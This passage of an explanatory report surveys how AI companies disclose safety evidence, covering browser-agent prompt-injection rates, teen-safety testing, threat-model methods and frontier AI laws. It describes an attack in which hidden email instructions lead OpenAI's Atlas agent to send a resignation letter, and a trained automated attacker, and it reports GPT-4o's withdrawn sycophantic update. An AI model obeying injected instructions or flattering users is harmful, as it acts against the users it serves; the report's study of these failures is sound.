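eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* lists some of the early safeguards. Users could keep Claude off particular websites and had to confirm risky actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked whole categories of site, including financial services. Willison still called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. For an agent that can act inside someone's accounts, it's hard to disagree. Anthropic said it had to fix some of the vulnerabilities before a general release, so it at least treated its own figures as a reason to wait.

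The zero in the bottom row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and it is real progress. But if the test still consists of 123 attacks, zero successes only shows with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 2.4%. Anthropic has also had this test since the pilot, long enough to train models against similar attacks.

A harder test lets the attacker adapt. When Anthropic released an improved version of the extension with Opus 4.5, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and measured the share of attempts that succeeded. Readers can easily mistake this rate for the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once, which would matter more to a user. If Anthropic calculated the 0.08% figure for Opus 4.8 in the same way, and the attempts were independent, that chance would be about 8% for an attacker with 100 tries.

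Google's published safety documentation varies by product. Staufer and colleagues found a system card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, an agent that operates a browser. They found none for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for workplace agents, although it was one of the eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns. Agents built on that platform can start work when an email arrives and finish without anyone watching.

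Perplexity, a much smaller company than Google, published research on defending against prompt injection. But the Index lists no safety results or outside tests for Perplexity's browser, Comet. During 2025, security researchers showed that a web page could give Comet commands and that a crafted link could extract data from services connected to it. Fortune reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, revealed one of these flaws. Brave had an obvious interest in finding it, but Comet's users also benefited.

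### How OpenAI reported a failure in Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack on Atlas, the company's browser, in detail. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks the browser's agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

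OpenAI found this attack with a language model that it had trained to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator predicts how the agent would respond. The attacker then receives a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, and it revises and retests the injection several times before producing a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, based on which of its attacks succeeded. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who can't read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

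The company then trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users.

This is a good threat model. It describes a clear chain of events, and OpenAI also lists other places where an attacker could hide instructions, such as calendar invitations and shared documents. OpenAI says much less about the repair. It doesn't give the attacker's success rate before or after the update, so readers can't tell whether the new model stops nearly every attack or only somewhat more than the old one. It also doesn't say when it found the attack or how long the repair took, although it calls the process a "rapid response loop". A researcher could test the updated browser with the resignation email, but a model that has learned to ignore that email might still follow an attacker's instructions in a different one.

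OpenAI also advises users to avoid broad requests, and gives the example of asking the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. The advice is sound, but people want an email assistant for roughly this kind of request.

In an earlier account, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, a few days after releasing it. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI blamed this partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its tests and a trial with users looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy.

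OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let such problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce changes along with their known limitations. Outsiders can read the announcements and measure sycophancy in each new model, but they can't tell whether a tester's concerns have ever blocked a launch unless OpenAI discloses it.

### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that people get this version automatically if they give an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI also publishes rules for how its models should treat minors, which forbid, for instance, violent role-play in the first person, even when it isn't graphic. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and eating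 disorders.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, tested these promises. It had run a large set of prompts on teenage accounts that summer, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports how often ChatGPT's replies to those prompts contained various kinds of help.

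| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A particular kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these resources, or a general medical one | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in replies that included any resource could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but the fall in hotline referrals probably isn't. The share of replies with a hotline referral fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%. It also fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug and alcohol problems. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. The clinicians thought much of the advice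 itself was sound, but Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

To test parental alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each one to a parent and held conversations of up to an hour that included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. Four alerts arrived during weeks of testing on older accounts. The group concluded that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of what a teenager writes.

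When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it then added this to its help pages. The delay may explain part of the difference, since the older accounts had been linked for weeks, but not all of it, since some of the new accounts had also passed the three-hour mark. Before that update, a parent who linked an account in the afternoon would have had no reason to expect a gap in alerts that evening. The outside test led OpenAI to publish a missing condition, which is a modest improvement.

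What the testers could prove depended on how each promise was worded. When they asked for a role-play in which a shooting breaks out at a carnival, ChatGPT said it would keep the violence non-graphic and then narrated the scene in the role of a father protecting his daughter. OpenAI's rule covers exactly this, so the reply was a breach. OpenAI had also told teenagers that ChatGPT "may remind you to take a break". Testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, which was enough to keep the promise because it said only "may".

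Age estimation was harder to judge. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then wrote about puberty, middle school and summer camp for a week. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never moved an account to the teen version. If OpenAI published an error rate, readers could tell whether these results were typical.

### Violence and crises

OpenAI announced further restrictions on 30 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence. If that happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. The company also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026.

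OpenAI has not committed to any particular measurements for the report. It promises "meaningful findings" and relevant data, and Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that this leaves OpenAI free to decide what is meaningful. The only figure in the announcement is that OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September. OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many conversations its staff had reviewed or how many referrals led to an arrest.

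It did link to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Because a mistaken referral can put an innocent person in jail and a missed one can lead to deaths, a useful safety report would count the referrals that police found baseless and the attacks by users whom OpenAI had not referred.

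California requires operators of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, to publish a protocol for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. A parent needs to know what triggers the protocol, whom the company contacts and how quickly, but an operator could satisfy most readers with a page that just promises to take every crisis seriously.

In Common Sense Media's tests of AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Other apps did badly. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, and the group rated one of the most popular an unacceptable risk. An operator's protocol would be far more convincing if it included results from a test like this.

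### Omada's method for health products

Omada Health, an American company that provides care online, took the unusual step of publishing the method its staff use to look for risks. The method, *PROMISE TO MAP* (2025), extends a 2019 checklist called INCLUDES NO DIRT, which covers familiar problems such as clinical errors and unlicensed practice. The new checklist adds twelve risks specific to AI, including prompt injection, misinformation and model theft, and their initials spell its name.

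In the white paper *PROMISE TO MAP*, Dougherty, Curry and colleagues work through the example of a chatbot connected to a database. The chatbot's model can request data without proving whom it is acting for, so it might fetch the wrong person's records. They put this under two of the twelve risks, excessive agency and disclosure of sensitive information, and rate the impact as high and the probability as unknown. Their remedy is to pass the user's access token through the chat, so that the database can refuse any request the user has no right to make.

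The method also sorts safeguards by when they work. Preventive safeguards block an attack, detective ones such as logs reveal it, and corrective ones such as a kill switch limit the damage afterwards. Teams that follow the method will at least have to think about what to do after an attack succeeds.

When a company publishes its method, security experts can criticise it and other companies can borrow it, but patients do not learn from it how safe the product they use is. *Omada Health Launches AI-Powered Meal Map to Transform Nutrition for Cardiometabolic Patients* (Pennic, 2025) describes Meal Map, an AI nutrition tool that Omada launched in October 2025, as a product for people with conditions such as heart disease and diabetes. A patient with diabetes might want to know how often it gives unsuitable advice about a meal, whether a clinician would notice, and what Omada would do about it.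 Dougherty and colleagues say that organisations must define what counts as an error and how many errors they will accept. The patient would learn more from the definitions and rates that Omada chose for Meal Map than from the whole list of risks.

Omada Health (2025) calls the method foundational to how it designs and builds its products. An outsider would need to see a completed threat model to confirm that. Visitors to Omada Health's *Trust Center* can request access to its security documents, which suits a business customer with a purchasing department much better than it suits a patient.

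### Image generators and child abuse

Outsiders can test a browser agent or a chatbot, but they can't freely test whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, because making such an image is a crime in many countries, even for a tester. The public therefore depends heavily on the companies' own figures. In 2024 several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, signed the Safety by Design commitments drawn up by the child-protection group Thorn and promised to report on their progress.

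OpenAI also publishes counts every six months. According to its *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. This shows that OpenAI detects and reports a lot of material. But the total doesn't separate images that users uploaded from images that OpenAI's models made, and only the second kind would show that the image generator had failed. The total could also rise because of more abuse, more users or better detection, which would call for different responses.

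For an image generator, more useful figures would be how many abusive requests the model refused, how many forbidden images a filter caught after the model made them, and how many the company learned about only from someone else. A company can publish these figures without revealing how to get past the filter.

### Why deployers publish less

HubSpot takes security seriously but publishes little about the safety of its Breeze agents. It holds several security and privacy certifications, puts a protective filter around the model and hired a firm to try to break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the firm's methods or findings. Companies that sell agents to businesses often publish certificates but not safety tests, probably because corporate buyers ask for certificates.

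HubSpot controls neither OpenAI's models nor what its customers build with them. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product whose makers can't fully see one another's contributions. HubSpot could test a typical agent, but a customer might build something quite different.

Most small companies also can't afford to train a model to attack their own product, as OpenAI did, or to hire a panel of psychiatrists. Deployers face weaker legal duties, because the new laws on frontier AI apply mainly to the largest developers. A small company that discloses a 3% failure rate may also lose customers to a rival that has never measured its own.

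These are good reasons for a deployer not to repeat the developer's tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, but much weaker reasons not to publish the product's own settings. Only the deployer knows which tools it connected, what the agent may do without asking and who responds when a customer reports a leak, and writing that down would take almost no effort.

### What a small deployer could publish

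Suppose five people run a company that sells the email assistant and rents the model behind it. They could reasonably publish a page like this invented one:

> The assistant runs on a rented model, and we link to the developer's system card. It can read your whole mailbox but cannot delete messages, and it asks you before it sends an attachment or spends money. We worry most that a hostile email could make it leak your documents. On 2 November we sent it 100 such emails, adapted from public examples, and it obeyed 3. In all three cases it still asked for approval before sending anything. We have not tested it with people in a mental health crisis, and it is not designed to help them. If three customers report a suspicious draft within a day, the assistant automatically stops sending attachments for everyone until one of us has investigated. We will describe every confirmed leak on this page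 within ten working days.

A test with 100 emails is small, and 3 failures are compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Customers would still learn more from it than they can about most of the agents in the Index, and one employee could run it in a few days. The automatic stop matters more for this company than for a large one because five people can't promise that someone will be awake at three in the morning to step in.

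Small companies can also use material that other companies publish. Omada's white paper includes a questionnaire that teams may adapt. OpenAI has released teen safety policies that other developers can build into their products, but it warns that these don't contain all of its internal policies or safeguards, so a deployer that uses them can't claim to protect teenagers as well as ChatGPT does. OpenAI also released a tool for detecting child abuse material and guidance for developers in November 2026, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

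The hardest part for a small company is keeping the page accurate. If the developer replaces the model, the result from 2 November no longer describes the product, even if the company hasn't changed its own code. The company can reduce this problem by staying on a fixed version of the model where the developer allows it, and by rerunning its 100 emails before it switches. Developers could help by notifying customers of each change, and by publishing results for common set-ups, such as a model with access to a mailbox, so that hundreds of small companies don't each have to run a worse test.

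## What does the law require companies to publish?

The new laws on frontier AI cover catastrophes and apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so none of them would make the five-person company publish that page. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and the European Union has a code of practice for similar developers. California also has a separate law on companion chatbots, which is closer to covering everyday products. Congress has not passed a federal equivalent.

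### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. Under the law, a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

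A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to serious incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

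SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics, but a large developer must follow whatever it publishes. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Now the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. A company that said its filter worked, and had good reason to believe so, would therefore not be liable if the filter turned out to fail. It would break the law if it said the filter was on while knowing it was off. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller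 one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts with each new model, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain all this, so companies that already published good ones had little new to write.

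Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check whether the redactions were justified.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can't request these reports. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly totals without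 company names, so journalists can't use them to check a particular company's promises.

Few events count as critical safety incidents. The main ones are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the definition. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that this high threshold saves companies work but could leave governments less able to deal with future harms.

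### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions and covers almost the same ten topics, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one.

It also gives them much less time to report a critical safety incident, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point is an improvement because a developer can't gain time by being slow to confirm the incident. California's period runs from "discovering" the incident, a word that SB 53 doesn't define.

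An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners and three contacts, and they must pay the office's running costs. A developer that fails to file the statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, such as breaking its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The office can also write rules and consider further publication requirements, so New York could require developers to publish more without passing another law.

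### Illinois's audits

Illinois's law, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. It has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York's law. It takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework under it until January 2028.

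The audits also start then. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer may require that this happen on site and without note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it fell short, and whether the senior staff in charge have the authority they need.

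The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state gets the same redacted copy, so officials may have to rely on the auditor's judgement about what is missing.

Neither California nor New York requires this kind of audit. An auditor with access to internal records could check, for instance, whether a developer paused a release when a test result required it to. But the audit confirms only that companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) makes clear, so a developer with a poor framework could pass every year.

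### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

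Signatories write a safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report that covers its risks, tests and safeguards and, as GovAI notes, describes how the model is supposed to behave. They send both documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. They publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

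European officials therefore see much more than the public does. In California, officials and the public both rely mainly on the published framework, while in the EU a company could satisfy the AI Office with a thorough report that the public never sees. That report can still help hold the company accountable, as long as the AI Office uses what it learns.

The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A single death is enough to require a report, whereas most of California's law concerns incidents with more than 50 victims.

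The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw that model. For models on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the American penalties.

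### The case for "trust but verify"

The three state laws follow an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". California's governor commissioned that report after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have created new liability for harm and required developers to be able to shut down their models. Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025) that SB 53 would follow the report's recommendations.

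Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argue that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them publish the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws.

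If a 2025 statute had required the tests of automated research that have since become too easy for Anthropic's models, developers would now be paying to run them and learning very little.

SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives documents and can sue, but the law doesn't require anyone to inspect developers' records routinely. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect employees who work on these risks when they report a danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

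According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, an earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits for some systems, but legislators removed that requirement. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened the law.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues think California should go further than SB 53 by developing better ways of evaluating models and making sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They have a stake in the issue, since Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report and another of the writers has since joined Anthropic, but their recommendations would place more demands on the companies. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bills California legislators introduced in December include proposals for independent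 oversight. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that one of these bills, AB 1, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been originally.

### Can companies choose easy rules?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, also complains that SB 53 lets a company publish a framework that requires it to do almost nothing. A company can drop a promise if it publishes the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days after the change. SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

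The complaint is accurate about the text, and the duty to comply could make the problem worse. A developer that promises to shut down a dangerous model within four hours breaks the law if it takes six, but it can take a week if it promises only "appropriate action". Lawyers reviewing a draft framework therefore have a good reason to recommend the vaguer wording.

A minimum standard would remove some of that temptation. New York's original bill required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised this standard, but a 2026 amendment replaced it with California's approach. More broadly, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

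Laws like SB 53 are useful, though they fall far short of guaranteeing that a company's safety framework is good. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 puts large developers on equal terms by making all of them do what the major ones already claimed to do. A developer under commercial pressure can still weaken its framework, but it can't quietly stop publishing one, and it has to explain each material change in public.

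### Does the paperwork add safety?

Other critics think the laws require too much. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation mostly approves of SB 53 but worries that reports could become a formality, such as the quarterly summaries of internal risk that developers must send even when nothing has changed. The example is a little unfair, because SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. But the Reason Foundation is right that the summaries will do little good unless the Office of Emergency Services has staff who can analyse them. Because the summaries are secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the office has such staff.

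In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants a federal law that overrides them. So far, though, the state laws are very similar. One detailed framework could satisfy all three states, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will meet California's deadline too. Audits and filing fees add to the cost, but only for companies with revenues above $500 million. All three laws also let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains, although Congress has yet to provide one. A draft bill described by Newsweek would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

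Slower releases could be a bigger drawback than paperwork. GovAI notes that frontier developers have sometimes launched models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. The EU's rules may explain part of this, but the UK has no comparable law.

### The gap for ordinary products

None of these laws covers the email assistant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on, host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers. The five-person company therefore has no obligations under New York's RAISE Act, even if its assistant can read a large number of mailboxes.

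The definitions also leave out some harms caused by a large developer's own products. If OpenAI's Dots sent 300 users' bank statements to a criminal, or its chatbot encouraged one user to commit suicide, the company would not have to report a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

Older laws fill part of the gap. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the privacy regulator unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Consumer law in many countries forbids deceptive claims about a product. But these laws don't require anyone to publish a threat model or a failure rate, and the ban on deception can discourage companies from doing so, because a company that publishes a wrong figure may have to defend it in court.

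Companion chatbots are an exception in California, where SB 243 requires operators of any size to publish details of their suicide and self-harm protocol on their websites. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. An operator may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. SB 243 is one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

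From July 2027, operators will also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but that number is hard to interpret because it could fall either when fewer users are in crisis or when the chatbot misses more of those who are. SB 243 doesn't require a test like Common Sense Media's, which would distinguish between the two.

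Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, while only public authorities can seek penalties under the frontier laws. SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A plain email assistant would probably be exempt, even if a user in a crisis had started to confide in it.

### The laws compared

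| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | SB 243 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Operators of companion chatbots |
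| What the company writes | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risk | Same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Framework and Model Reports | Suicide protocol, and yearly reports from July 2027 |
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and audit report | Summaries, where necessary | Details of the protocol and yearly data |
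| What the company may redact | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything other laws protect | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | No specific rule |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
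| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a state office for filings | Attorney General, with a state agency for filings | European Commission | Injured users |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

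## Are the published documents specific enough to check?

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the Attorney General first has to show what the company promised and that it broke that promise. Several groups have graded the documents, and their findings suggest that proving a violation will often be hard.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In December 2025 it published scores for twelve companies' frameworks, based on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from a method by Campos and colleagues, which also came from SaferAI. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked that it was consistent across companies. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and SaferAI published its reasons for every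 score.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding risks and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts and how it measures it | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
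| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column gives the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. Governance scores highest in that column and risk analysis lowest, although the medians are close together.

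One criterion is whether a company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. Meta got 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google, which ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms, got 10%. No company scored above 10% on a related criterion, which is whether it combines severity with probability. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable.

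SaferAI concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, so even a reader who knew what the competitor had done couldn't predict Anthropic's response.

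The scores have limits, most of which SaferAI acknowledges. The graders read only the frameworks, so a careless company with a well-drafted document can outscore a careful one that writes little down. They also gave credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to identify a dangerous model in time. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. It disclosed this, but its involvement is still a reason to treat that result with some caution.

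### What OpenAI's framework obliges OpenAI to do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines a single document more closely. The paper uses a method from affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easier or harder for the people who use it. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked barrier stops cars altogether.

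Coggins and colleagues classified passages about OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee by how strongly each passage steers their actions. The strongest labels, "demand" and "refuse", are for rules that nobody can bypass. "Request", "encourage" and "discourage" are weaker, and "allow" is neutral.

Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework does not demand any risk evaluation or safeguard. They also compared it with MIT's list of 24 categories of AI risk. OpenAI requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. In the other 18 it only allows evaluation, and these include privacy leaks, fraud and over-reliance, which all matter for the email assistant. The chief executive can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision "where necessary",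 but Coggins and colleagues classify this too as only a request.

The main result follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, and by that standard no company policy could demand anything. They wrote before SB 53 took effect, so they could not consider how fines might turn some requests into obligations. Their claim that OpenAI *encourages* the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities also seems too strong. OpenAI had dropped that level from the framework because it made no practical difference, and "allows" would be fairer.

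Their finding about who decides is much harder to dispute because it follows from OpenAI's own wording. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) raised the same problem, and the index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

### Two broader indices

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of its index. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

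For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud haven't published frameworks, but each got a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The panel complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative, which leaves the public unsure what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. No company's overall grade was above C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

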